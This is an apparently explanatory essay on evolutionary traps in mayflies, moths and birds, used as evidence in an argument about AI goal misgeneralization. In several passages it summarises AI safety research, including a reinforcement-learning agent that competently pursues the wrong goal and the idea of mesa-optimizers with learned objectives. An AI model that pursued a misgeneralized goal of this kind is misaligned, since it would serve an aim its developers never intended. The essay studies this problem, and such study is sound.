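# How animals that barely plan come to act against their own fitness

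## Fitness, proxies and the question the animal cases are meant to answer

On May and June evenings near Budapest, female mayflies lay their eggs on a dry asphalt road a few metres from the stream they grew up in. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, put one female's packet at 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die on the road. In what sense has the mayfly gone wrong?

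The mayfly's eyes and wings work. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects, meaning light that vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane. For most of their history, little else near a stream reflected light this way, but smooth dark asphalt does. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, a case in which rapid change makes a formerly reliable cue lead animals to a harmful choice.

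Such cases have also become evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure, but the system can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. If it competently pursues that goal in new conditions, this is called goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as one of the ways AI models become misaligned. It is often compared to natural selection, usually with humans as the example. Selection favoured people who left descendants, but people came to want food, love and sometimes no children. Because humans plan, it is hard to use them to test what planning contributes. Mayflies are more useful for this because they hardly plan, if they plan at all.

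### Why animals follow cues

Fitness means an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, treat it as the expected result of having a certain inherited design, not the number of offspring one individual happens to leave. If a trout eats a mayfly that was heading to a perfect stretch of river, the mayfly was unlucky rather than badly designed. Field biologists can't observe expectations, so they estimate fitness from survival or the number of young.

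A proxy is a cue or internal signal that guides behaviour because it used to go with fitness. Part of the reason selection leaves animals with proxies, and not a direct concern for having descendants, is that an animal often has to choose before it could know the consequences. Robertson and Hutto (2006) illustrate this timing problem in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* with an imagined insect-eating bird that settles where the foliage looks fresh and green, because green foliage normally means plenty of insects later in the season. Some animals die before they could learn how their choice of where to lay eggs turned out. According to Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, adults of this Danube mayfly die by the morning after they emerge, and the eggs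 hatch the following April.

The rest of the answer has to do with knowledge. Two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked it out for human tastes with a small model. An agent can accept an option (eating some food, say) or reject it. Acceptance leads to success, meaning survival for long enough to reproduce, with probability *p*, and rejection leads to success with probability *q*. The ideal rule is therefore to accept whenever *p* − *q* > 0. The agent doesn't see *p* and *q*, though. It gets noisy signals of both and forms an estimate, δ, of the difference between them. Give success a utility of 1 and the act of accepting a utility of *y*, and the agent accepts whenever

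$$y + \delta > 0.$$

If the agent processes its signals flawlessly, the best value of *y* is zero. Such an agent has no appetite and eats only because it understands that eating helps it survive and reproduce. If the processing is flawed, the best *y* is not zero, except in special cases, so selection favours a taste for the act itself. Samuelson and Swinkels use carrots as an example. Selection can easily adjust a liking for carrots, because people with a better-tuned liking leave more children, however indirect the effect. An innate understanding of vitamin A would be much harder to evolve, because trial and error would have to search a vastly larger space of possible brains. The model is about people, but the constraint is presumably tighter for an insect.

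A proxy can therefore be the best design available to an animal that knows little, as long as the old correlation holds. Divergence from fitness happens when the correlation fails and the animal, by following the proxy, gets less fitness than it would have from another option open to it. Tooby and Cosmides give a human example. Growing up together was a reliable sign of kinship among our ancestors, and people tend to lose sexual interest in those they grew up with. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and the children later avoided one another as partners, even though they had no genetic reason to.

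### Four kinds of control

The simplest way for a cue to produce behaviour is a reflex, a fixed response to a stimulus. A sudden loud noise makes an animal startle, and Greggor and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* that some noises, such as the crack of a firearm, are so intense that animals may never learn to ignore them. An inherited preference for a cue allows more flexible behaviour. The mayfly, for example, is attracted to polarized light without having learned the attraction from experience. She flies to and fro over the road, turns back at the edge of a dark, smooth patch and lands inside it.

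Habits are learned from experience, and psychologists detect them by making the reward unappealing. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever, for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and returned the animals to the task with no reward on offer. Those with only modest training responded less, so the expected reward must have been driving their behaviour. An animal acting out of habit keeps responding even though it no longer wants the reward.

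Planning means choosing an action by comparing the predicted outcomes of several. A prey animal that sees a predator is planning if it works out where each of several escape routes would leave it and picks one on that basis. Planning takes a lot of computation, as *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* explains, but it lets the animal respond flexibly to circumstances it has never met.

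"Minimal planning" covers reflexes, inherited preferences and learned habits. The boundaries are gradual. Actions turn into habits with enough repetition, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, so the same lever press can change category within one animal's life. Researchers can also misjudge a case in either direction. Simpler strategies often produce behaviour that looks planned, a difficulty that *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* treats as central to the field. Conversely, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a test which spoils the reward too weakly will pass off goal-directed actions as habits. (And an animal that presses less for a spoiled reward has shown that it keeps the outcome in memory, which is still some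 way short of comparing several outcomes.)

Planners also rely on proxies. Tooby and Cosmides argue that planning depends on sorting new situations into categories shaped by ancestral conditions. A planner can therefore follow a misleading cue, though with more steps between the cue and the action.

### What "stronger optimization" could mean

Optimization strength is how hard a process pushes toward a target, and the animal cases can involve three such processes. The first is natural selection on the species, which has pushed mayflies hard toward laying eggs in water because a female that misses the water leaves no offspring. The second is search inside the animal, which is stronger the more options the animal considers and the further ahead it predicts. Mayflies do little or no search. The third is selection on an exploiter. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and selection on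 cuckoos favours traits that get the host to accept and feed the young. Asphalt also attracts mayflies, but no selection process has favoured roads that attract more of them.

The strength of the search inside an animal and the strength of the selection that shaped it can vary separately. Calling mayflies weak optimizers is true of the search but misleading about the selection. A claim about whether divergence depends on optimization strength means very little unless it is clear which process is meant.

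### How much the animal loses

"Mild" needs a measure as well. The depth of loss for an affected animal is

$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{fitness from the chosen option}}{\text{fitness from the best available option}}.$$

If a mayfly lays all her eggs on asphalt when a stream is within reach, the depth of her loss is 1, the maximum. If a bird raises two young on average when it could have raised three in nearby habitat, the depth is one third. The spread of a loss is the share of the population affected, and its persistence is the number of generations it lasts.

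Depth and spread can rank traps differently. If the unaffected animals all take their best option and every animal would otherwise have done equally well, the average loss across the population is depth times spread. A trap that makes 1 percent of animals lose all their young reduces the population's output of young by 1 percent. One that makes every animal lose a tenth of its young reduces it by 10 percent. Robertson and Hutto note that a trap can persist if it covers a very small area relative to the good habitat, because it then exerts only minor selection on the population as a whole. Schlaepfer and colleagues (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, warn that a population may fall below a critical size and die out before it adapts. A loss can therefore be brief because the population went extinct, so it matters why the loss ended as well as when.

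The word "available" in the formula also matters. If stronger rivals have pushed a bird into poor scrub, its low breeding success isn't divergence, because the bird is doing the best it can with the options it has. For this reason Robertson and Hutto don't accept the presence of many animals in a bad habitat as proof of a trap. They ask for evidence that the animals like the bad habitat at least as much as a better one, and that those who settle there do worse. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (Robertson and Chalfoun 2016) describes animals preferring the most dangerous option even when better ones are available.

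### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

An animal can lose fitness because it fails at what it is doing, or because it does the wrong thing well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training an agent to reach a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Dying or getting stuck on the way would have been a failure of competence, but this agent competently pursued the wrong thing. They formally define goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent earns little of the intended reward but behaves more like something pursuing a reward than like an unoptimized "device".

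Kriska and colleagues saw all six mayfly species they studied behave over the road near Budapest as they do over water. Females zigzagged into the breeze as usual and touched the surface from time to time as they laid their eggs. The fathead minnows that Greggor and colleagues mention clearly fail at perception, because in cloudy water they can't see a new predator well enough to learn to respond to it.

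The mayfly is harder to classify than she looks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) adds the condition that the system must have the capabilities needed for the intended goal. She has most of them, since the stream ran one to five metres from the road and she can fly to it and lay there. But she apparently can't tell dry asphalt from water, and one could fairly call that a missing capability. AI researchers have the same trouble, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes missing capabilities and competent pursuit of the wrong goal as often hard to tell apart. On balance, the mayfly seems closer to competent pursuit, because her whole routine is intact but polarized light no longer reliably indicates water.

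The classification has practical consequences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) observes that a better predictive model would probably help a planning system that fails through incompetence, but could make matters worse in a system with the wrong goal by helping it plan toward that goal more effectively. Similarly, sharper polarization vision might just bring a mayfly to the road sooner.

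### Two readings of the animal cases

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish organisms that carry out inherited heuristics from organisms that also optimize. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. This definition doesn't depend on what the system's behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. They call an optimizer a mesa-optimizer when it was itself produced by an optimization process, such as training.

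Hubinger and colleagues say that most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and "merely implement heuristics that have been pre-selected by evolution". Human brains also run goal-directed optimization, so people can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers or deciding against children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an evocative analogy, and how much it can support is disputed. They don't say where insects or birds belong, but by their definition a mayfly presumably belongs with plants, and a mouse that plans its route belongs with humans, at least while it is planning. Hubinger and colleagues classify by internal structure, whereas Langosco and colleagues classify by behaviour, so an animal can competently pursue the wrong thing without having an optimizer inside it.

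People draw two lessons from animals that barely plan. The first is that divergence between proxy and fitness doesn't depend on optimization strength, because a mayfly that does no planning and a human who does a lot both act against their fitness. On this view, all that matters is whether the proxy still tracks fitness. The second is that divergence without planning is real but mild, and that serious losses require a creature or machine that can plan toward the wrong goal. The two lessons are compatible if "strength" means the strength of selection on the species. They conflict if it means how much the animal itself plans and the first lesson is meant to cover the size of the loss as well as whether it occurs.

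The claim about mildness is easier to refute, since one species that doesn't plan and suffers deep, widespread losses over many generations would be enough. The mayflies' losses are deep, but data from one road near Budapest don't show how widespread or persistent they are. Testing the claim of independence requires comparisons in which one kind of optimization varies while the others stay roughly fixed. The test must also separate whether divergence occurs from whether it grows with the strength of optimization, because it might occur at every strength and still grow. Comparing a mayfly with a childless human addresses only whether divergence occurs.

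## Moths and artificial light: a reflex given a false signal

Most moths and other insects circling a lamp aren't steering toward it, unlike the mayflies that fly to the asphalt road and land on it. Recent high-speed recordings suggest that they circle because a reflex for staying upright goes wrong near the light.

### How a lamp bends a flight path

A flying insect needs to know which way is up. Large fliers such as dragonflies and butterflies get some help from passive stability, the body's tendency to right itself in the air. Smaller insects can't glide, and most of the senses they use to correct a roll detect how fast the body is turning, not its angle. They use light to judge the angle. Throughout the history of insect flight, the sky has been the brightest thing in view, even at night, and especially at short wavelengths (ultraviolet to blue). Most flying insects therefore turn their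 backs toward the brightest region they can see. This reflex, called the dorsal light response, keeps them level under an open sky.

Insects steer by tilting their bodies, which is why a lamp can disrupt their flight. The wings push the insect in a nearly fixed direction relative to its body, forward and toward its back, so when the body tilts, the push tilts with it. If a lamp on the left outshines the sky, the insect rolls until its back faces the lamp. The push then points partly to the left, and the path curves left. The lamp is still on the left after the turn, so the insect keeps curving and ends up in a loop. If the lamp is behind it, turning its back to the light pitches its nose up, and it climbs steeply, loses speed and stalls. If it flies directly over the lamp, the same response flips it upside down, and the push that was holding it up drives it toward the ground.

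### What the recordings showed

Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed all three behaviours. At field stations in Costa Rica, they used pairs of synchronised cameras, mostly at 500 frames a second, under infrared light that the insects apparently couldn't see. They made 477 recordings of insects from ten orders. In 125 recordings with an ultraviolet bulb facing down, they saw loops in 96, stalls in 82 and flips in 83, often several in the same recording. In 41 recordings without a lamp, they saw three stalls and no loops or flips. They sorted the behaviours by eye, which they admit was somewhat subjective.

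For exact measurements, they took insects into a laboratory tent two metres across. They glued a small L-shaped frame with three reflective markers to each insect's thorax and tracked it with eight cameras. They mainly tested two dragonflies (the common darter and the migrant hawker), yellow underwing moths (two related species, pooled) and Lorquin's atlas moth. This gave 538 flight tracks from only 27 animals. All four kinds flew mostly at right angles to the direction of the lamp, and few flights went straight at it.

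To measure the tilt, Fabian and colleagues compared two horizontal directions, the one in which the insect's back leaned, $\hat{d}$, and the one in which the lamp lay, $\hat{l}$. Both are arrows of length one, and the index is their dot product:

$$\text{tilt index} = \hat{d} \cdot \hat{l}.$$

The measure of tilt equals 1 when the insect's back leans straight toward the lamp, 0 when it leans at right angles and −1 when it leans away. Near the lamp, the averages were 0.84 for the common darter, 0.79 for the migrant hawker and 0.82 for both kinds of moth. The value for common darters flying in darkness was 0.17. Yellow underwings normally cruised with a sideways tilt of about 14 degrees, but their median tilt near the lamp was 48 degrees.

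A high index doesn't prove much by itself, because an insect that circled a lamp for some other reason would also have to lean inward, as a cyclist does on a bend. Moving the light helps show whether the lean causes the circling or results from it. In the field, the researchers spread a white sheet on the ground and lit it from above with a shrouded ultraviolet lamp. Insects flying over the sheet flipped in 42 of 46 recordings, and many tumbled to the ground. The researchers then stretched a sheet overhead and lit it from below, so it glowed like a patch of sky. Insects flew along underneath it without looping, stalling or flipping in 47 of 55 recordings. Paths near a bare lamp were a median of 3.21 times as long as the straight-line distance covered, compared with 1.21 times under the glowing sheet.

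Small insects behaved the same way in a clear box 20 centimetres on a side. They flew up steadily when ultraviolet light came from above, but when it came from below, honeybees, small moths, caddisflies and most of the flies tipped over soon after take-off and crashed.

### A steering rule with three terms

Could tilting alone keep an insect at a lamp? Fabian and colleagues built a simulated insect to find out. At every time step its body rotates according to the sum

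$$\text{steering} = k_1\theta + k_2\gamma + k_3\beta.$$

θ is the angle between the insect's back and the line to the lamp, and the term *k*₁θ turns the back toward the light. γ is the angle between the back and the true vertical, and *k*₂γ represents everything that turns the insect upright without light, including passive stability. β is the angle between the body's long axis and the direction of travel, and *k*₃β keeps the insect pointing the way it is going. Each *k* sets how fast the body turns for a given error. Gravity, air drag and the fixed push from the wings determine where the insect goes.

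With *k*₁ at 15 per second, *k*₂ at 1 and *k*₃ at 15, an error relative to the lamp produces fifteen times as much turning as an equal error relative to the vertical. The same settings reproduced the loop, the stall and the dive, with only the starting position changed.

The researchers then ran 300 five-second simulations in which they drew *k*₁ and *k*₂ at random between 0 and 20, varied the drag and the push, and started the insect anywhere within five metres of the lamp along each axis. Over the last three seconds, the distance to the lamp changed by a median of −0.06 metres per second, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the insects were neither closing in nor getting away. Without the light term, they left at a median of 1.85 metres per second. Tilting is therefore enough to trap an insect, even without carefully chosen settings, but a simulation can't rule out that real insects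 also do something else.

### Rival explanations

The best-known rival explanation is that moths use the moon as a compass. The moon is so far away that its direction hardly changes as a moth flies, so a moth that holds it at a constant angle flies straight. A moth that does the same with a nearby lamp has to keep turning, and follows a logarithmic spiral into the light. Fabian and colleagues didn't see such spirals. They also hung two lamps outdoors and switched from one to the other while an insect was circling. An insect using a compass should keep the light on the same side of its body, but 25 of the 37 insects that went on to circle the second lamp reversed direction. Most of the 37 were butterflies, but the noctuid moths among them reversed in 9 of 12 trials.

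Their simulation of a corrupted compass is weaker evidence. They report that the simulated insects escaped from the lamp, but their figure of −1.75 metres per second would mean approach under the sign convention they use elsewhere. Either way, the shapes of the simulated paths matched real flights poorly.

Some moths do have a celestial compass. *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night* (2025) describes tethered moths that held their seasonal migratory direction by the stars alone, with the magnetic field cancelled. Artificial light can also interfere with this kind of navigation. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025) reports that migrating fall armyworm moths turned away from the glow of lit areas and toward darker sky. This response to light pollution would carry moths away from lamps.

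According to the escape theory, an insect treats a lamp as a gap in dark foliage and heads for the opening. Flight at right angles to the lamp is hard to reconcile with this theory, but some insects do fly straight in. *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects* (Owens and Lewis, 2018) reports that insects spiral, orbit or fly directly toward a light, depending on the species. In indoor tests of one forest moth, reported in *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025), 33.3 percent of males flew directly toward the lamp, compared with 0.6 percent of females that weren't laying eggs. Escape, or something like it, may therefore partly explain the behaviour of some species, even though it fails as a general explanation.

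Heat is the easiest explanation to dismiss, because LEDs give off almost no infrared radiation and still trap huge numbers of insects. Some insects do seek out fires because they live on recently burned ground, but The World (2024) explains that most of the insects around a light aren't of that kind.

The case against blinding is less complete. Fabian and colleagues argue that blinded insects wouldn't fly such predictable, lamp-centred paths. In *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024) tested light more like that of a passing car. They caught 428 moths of 64 species, let them adapt to darkness and released most of them about a metre from a ten-second pulse of light. They released 42 in the dark for comparison. Much of the behaviour fitted the dorsal account, but many moths began zigzagging almost at once, without first flying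 toward the lamp. A moth's eyes can take more than half an hour to readjust to darkness, so a sudden beam may well remove the visual feedback the moth needs to stay stable. The experiment couldn't identify the mechanism, and steady lamps and headlights quite possibly disrupt flight in different ways.

The newest challenge treats flying to light as an adaptation. *Why are insects attracted to light?* (Gollo, 2026) proposes that on mating flights a shared light source brings the sexes together by lining up their flight with gradients of pheromone, the scent that attracts mates. In its simulations, a light-seeking strategy took over the population in more than 90 percent of runs when the insects slid a good deal as they turned. The males' stronger response in *Lymantria xylina* would fit this idea. But the evidence comes from simulated insects, and a benefit from meeting mates does not explain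 why real ones turn upside down above a bulb. In *Why insects orbit light at night* (2024), Fabian told Physics Today that this flip in particular is the behaviour no other theory explains.

### Insects that lamps don't trap

In the laboratory, oleander hawkmoths flew right over upward-facing bulbs without looping or flipping. Across 71 tracks from three moths, their tilt index was 0.24, barely above that of a dragonfly in the dark. Yet outdoor lamps readily catch the same species. Science News Explores' *Which way is up?* reports two guesses from Sondhi about why, which are that insects can sometimes suppress the response or that they learn over time to avoid artificial light.

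Fruit flies (*Drosophila*) also flew normally with light below them. A possible reason is that flies have halteres, small gyroscopic organs that sense rotation. In *Flight in the dark*, Maya, Lerner and colleagues (2026) switched off the lights while insects were flying. Honeybees, which have no halteres, crashed within about a tenth of a second, while fruit flies and mosquitoes slowed down, changed course and flew on. Halteres can't be the whole explanation, because the other flies that Fabian and colleagues tested also have them, yet crashed when ultraviolet light came from below. Those flies didn't crash over a white LED, so the colour of the light matters too. Halteres also measure turning rather than position, so if an insect keeps track of "up" by adding up its turns, its estimate will gradually drift.

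The moon is often low in the sky, and at dawn or at the edge of a forest the brightest region is off to one side, yet insects don't lean over and circle then. The theory should explain this but doesn't yet. Fabian and colleagues say they don't understand it, though they suggest that the eye may adapt locally to the brighter region.

### Do lamps pull insects in from far away?

The recordings cover the last metre or two, and a reflex that traps insects close to a lamp doesn't explain how they got there. Fabian said in Ravate's announcement for Imperial College, *Flying insects become disorientated and trapped by artificial light*, that the team knew what happened one metre from a light but not at 100 metres.

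Degen and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, have the best data on this. On summer nights in Germany, they released male moths one at a time in the middle of a ring of six sodium streetlights, each 85 metres away, with the lights on for about half of the moths. Each moth carried a transponder weighing about ten milligrams, and radar tracked it for up to a kilometre. The researchers had expected most of the moths to fly to a lamp, but only 4 percent did. Fabian and colleagues give a figure of 2 moths out of 50, but they cite an early version of this work for it, so it is almost certainly the same finding, not independent evidence.

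Even at that distance, hawkmoths and lappet moths both flew more winding paths when the lamps were on, and the lamps acted as a barrier to lappet moths whenever the moon wasn't available as a guide. The University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024) reports a total of 95 moths of four species and quotes Degen saying the group doesn't yet understand how the moon and the lamps interact. Neither a compass nor a tilt reflex obviously predicts all of these results.

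*Towards Insect-Friendly Road Lighting* cites attraction distances of more than 20 metres for moths and more than 40 for caddisflies and mayflies. A lamp's visibility seems to matter more than its output. *Reducing the fatal attraction of nocturnal insects* (2024) describes a field experiment in which shielded lamps with a narrowly aimed beam attracted hardly more insects than unlit ones, while dimming ordinary lamps to a fifth of their output made no significant difference. This roughly fits the idea that insects respond to whatever is brightest in view, since even a dimmed lamp outshines the night sky.

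### What lamps cost insects

Descriptions of moths at lamps usually mention that they die, but rarely how many. The University of Würzburg describes insects circling until bats catch them or they fall to the ground exhausted, and Candolin (2024), in *Coping with light pollution in urban environments*, lists death on contact and exhaustion, but neither gives a death rate. Figures for lost mating are missing too. Degen and colleagues say only that disturbed flight may reduce reproductive success, and Candolin mentions glow-worm females that fail to attract males near artificial light without saying what share of them go unmated.

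Researchers have mostly measured behaviour that ought to be dangerous. In the headlight experiment, 86 percent of moths released in darkness flew straight up, which is probably the safe response, but only 37 percent of those given a pulse of light did. Fabusova and colleagues found that moths were 25.5 times as likely to fly erratically or into the lamp under the cool white LEDs common in modern headlights as in darkness. That ratio is probably imprecise because the dark group had so few moths.

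Some moths drop into a steep power dive when they hear a hunting bat. Wakefield, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Light-emitting diode street lights reduce last-ditch evasive manoeuvres by moths*, played recorded bat calls and saw fewer dives under an LED street light than in the dark. *Light might suppress both types of sound‐evoked antipredator flight in moths* proposes that light might also suppress the gentler turns moths make when a bat is still far off. It also discusses two older experiments in which light traps caught fewer moths when they played ultrasound. In one of them, the traps playing ultrasound took 35 percent of the catch and the silent traps took 65 percent. Moths near a light therefore evidently keep some of their defences. These experiments measured evasion, not how many moths the bats ate.

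Artificial light may harm moths more by making them inactive than by drawing them to lamps. Briolat, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Severe and widespread reductions in night-time activity of nocturnal moths*, put 843 moths of 23 species into small outdoor chambers and filmed them through the night. White LEDs at 10 lux, about the level directly below a streetlight, cut the moths' activity by 85 percent on average compared with natural darkness. Amber light of the same intensity, often sold as kinder to wildlife, reduced activity by about as much. A moth that sits still all night isn't feeding or finding a mate, though the experiment didn't measure either. The effect may depend on the set-up, because the laboratory study *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light* (2023) found no change in overall activity as the light grew brighter.

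Only one of these studies comes close to measuring an effect on a population. *Street lighting has detrimental impacts on local insect populations* (2021) reports 47 percent fewer caterpillars in lit hedgerows and 33 percent fewer in lit grass margins than in unlit ones. The losses were greater under LEDs than under sodium lamps, even though LEDs attract similar numbers of moths or slightly fewer. The paper therefore suggests that flight to light may not be the main cause, which would mean that its figures don't measure the harm from the dorsal light response.

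The depth and spread of the losses from circling itself are largely unknown. A moth that dies at a lamp before mating loses all its fitness, a depth of 1. But only 4 percent of the males released among streetlights reached one, and not all of those necessarily died. In *Lymantria xylina*, egg-laying females didn't respond to light at all, so counts of trapped males may overstate the damage to the next generation. The losses are presumably not trivial, since ermine moths from cities are less attracted to light than rural ones, which may be a result of selection. But the evidence on circling doesn't establish whether divergence without planning is severe or mild.

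### Proxy pursuit or loss of control?

The moth doesn't seek the lamp, so it isn't obvious that it is pursuing anything. It is arguably proxy pursuit because the direction of the brightest light used to indicate "up", and knowing which way is up keeps an insect in the air. Near a lamp the insect carries out the response accurately, and under a glowing sheet the same response keeps it level, so nothing inside it has broken. Fabian told Michigan Public for *'Like moths to a flame'?* (2024) that the mechanism "works beautifully until somebody invents the lamp". The insect is also physically capable of doing better, since circling insects dispersed when a gust of wind arose and could presumably fly normally afterwards.

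The case for a failure of flight control starts from the fact that a moth that turns over above a bulb and hits the ground has lost the ability to fly, at least for the moment. The mayfly's egg-laying routine stays intact over asphalt, and the video-game agent that ran past the coin still got over every obstacle. The moth is more like an agent that keeps tripping. In Physics World's *Researchers solve mystery of why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Sondhi similarly described a subverted stability reflex rather than disrupted navigation. On this reading, brightness works like the horizon indicator in an aircraft, and a pilot whose indicator is wrong may fly into a hillside without having aimed for it.

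The two sides are judging different behaviours. The moth is very good at keeping its back to the light, but its flight is a failure. In the steering rule, raising *k*₁ sharpens the response to light and would presumably hold the insect at the lamp more firmly, whereas sharper reflexes should help an insect that was merely clumsy. Raising *k*₂ strengthens the pull toward the true vertical and should help free the insect. Fabian and colleagues didn't map these effects separately, but if this is right, the fault lies in what the response tracks and not in how well the insect performs it.

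So the moth diverges from fitness by following a proxy, in the sense used here. But it's a poor example of an animal competently pursuing the wrong goal, because the proxy works at such a low level of its control system that following it disrupts all the higher-level behavior that depends on it. If Gollo's theory is right and moths fly to light to find mates, the moth is a better example, because at a lamp it is searching competently in the wrong place, much like the mayfly.

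A moth resting under a streetlight may be a better example than one circling it. Fabusova and colleagues consider the possibility that bright light sets off a daytime response, in which the moth takes shelter or stays put. The moth would then be carrying out its normal daytime behavior correctly, but at night, when it should be feeding and mating. The drop in activity that Briolat and colleagues measured would fit this hypothesis. But their moths had no dark place to go, so we can't infer from the 85 percent figure how many wild moths would stay in the light if they could leave.

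## Ecological traps: when animals prefer the worse habitat

Unlike moths shut in a lit chamber, birds looking for a nest site in spring can usually choose between kinds of habitat, and a biologist can record which kind they take first and how many young they raise there. A worse habitat is an ecological trap when animals like it as much as a better one, or more. Studies of such traps compare options open to the same animals, so they come closer than the work on lamps does to measuring how far animals act against their own fitness.

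### Three ways a trap can form

Animals choose where to settle by how good a place looks, which can differ from how good it is for raising young. Robertson and Hutto point out that a trap can therefore form in three ways: a habitat can start to look better without improving, get worse without looking worse, or look better while getting worse.

They illustrate the possibilities with hypothetical birds. Suppose a bird judges habitat by the density of shrubs, and a restoration project plants shrubs on poor land. If the project matches the normal density, the bird can't tell the poor land from good land and is equally likely to settle on either. If it plants shrubs more densely than that, the poor land looks better than any natural habitat, and the bird prefers it. Or suppose forest managers spray a wood against insects. The leaves stay green, so a bird that relies on green leaves to choose habitat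 settles where its young will go hungry. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the bird finds the wood more attractive than before, even though it is now worse habitat.

Robertson and Hutto call a trap "severe" if animals prefer it to better habitat, and an "equal-preference" trap if they are as likely to settle in one as in the other. The word "severe" is a little misleading, because it describes the animals' preference for the trap and not the harm it does. Each animal in a severe trap might lose only one chick in ten, while an equal-preference trap could kill every animal that enters it. Preference mainly affects how many animals are caught. An equal-preference trap catches animals roughly in proportion to how much of the landscape it covers, but a severe trap also draws them out of better habitat.

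Two of the field studies that Robertson and Hutto discuss illustrate the difference. Lloyd and Martin (2005) studied the chestnut-collared longspur, a small grassland bird, in native prairie and in fields of a single introduced plant. Males arrived and females laid on about the same dates in both habitats, so the birds apparently liked them equally. But predators took more nests in the introduced vegetation, and the chicks there grew more slowly and were lighter when they left the nest. Remeš (2003) found that the blackcap, a European warbler, settled in a plantation of introduced black locust trees before natural floodplain forest, even though it lost more nests to predators in the plantation. The plantation's shrubs probably come into leaf earlier, which may attract the birds.

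### What counts as proof

To establish that a habitat is a trap, Robertson and Hutto require evidence that

1. animals prefer the habitat, or like it as much as another;
2. some reasonable stand-in for fitness, such as survival or number of young, differs between the habitats;
3. animals in the preferred (or equally liked) habitat do worse than animals in the other.

Preference is the hardest of these to measure, since animals may live in a bad habitat only because rivals pushed them out of a better one. *Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes* (2023) therefore examines when thick-billed longspurs in Montana settle in each habitat. Suppose the birds raise fewer young in crop fields than on native prairie. The crops are a trap if the birds prefer them, but just an overflow area if the birds settle there only after the prairie has filled up.

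Robertson and Hutto suggest five kinds of evidence that animals prefer a habitat. Researchers can record where the first arrivals settle, where the dominant individuals live, and which sites animals return to in later years. They can also measure how much the number of animals in each habitat varies, because animals should fill a preferred habitat every year and use a less preferred one only when the population is large. The fifth method is a choice experiment, which is the most direct but leaves out much of what an animal faces in the wild, such as competitors.

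By this standard the evidence in 2006 was thin. Robertson and Hutto collected 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap or that other researchers cited as having done so. Only 8 had a reasonable measure of preference, while 18 relied on density. Five used artificial nests to measure predation, which can't reveal a preference because no bird chose the sites. Only one paper, on Edith's checkerspot butterfly, estimated both adult survival and breeding success. Five papers met all three criteria. Robertson and Hutto rated the evidence as strong in three, on mayflies at asphalt, dragonflies at crude oil and indigo buntings at forest edges. They rated the longspur and blackcap studies as weak because neither had replicated its comparison.

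Researchers had proved a trap in five of the 45 studies, but that is not an estimate of how often animals fall into one, because many of the studies had set out to answer some other question. Robertson and Hutto conclude that traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. They warn that even a study that meets the criteria can mislead if it is short, because a nest site that does badly this year may still be the best choice over many years.

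### What later reviews found

Hale and Swearer (2016) reviewed the field again in *Ecological traps* and found that most research had compared a few habitat patches close together, though managers need to know what happens to whole populations. In a more specialised review of how birds respond to introduced plants, Stinson and Pejchar (2017) found evidence of traps in 39 percent of the articles that assessed whether they occurred.

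The best count of careful tests is in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*, for which Swearer, Morris and colleagues (2021) reviewed 518 studies of how marine animals respond to human changes such as pollution, fishing and new structures. Only 17 percent of the studies measured both preference and fitness, and 18 combined an experimental test of preference with a direct measure of survival or reproduction. Six of those 18 found results consistent with a trap, seven found that the animals preferred the better habitat, and five found no clear difference in fitness between the habitats.

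*What do we know (and need to know) about the role of urban habitats* (2021) combined 646 measurements from 38 papers on 29 species, mostly birds. Overall, urban habitats worked more as safe sites than as traps. Many species preferred the more urban places and did as well or better there. However, results varied widely between studies and depended partly on how researchers had measured preference and fitness. The sample may also be biased, because researchers can't measure a species in a city where a trap has already wiped it out.

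Researchers tend to look for traps where they already suspect one, so these percentages are not estimates of how common traps are in nature. They are still evidence that animals don't always choose badly after a sudden change. In the marine studies with the best methods, good choices were about as common as traps.

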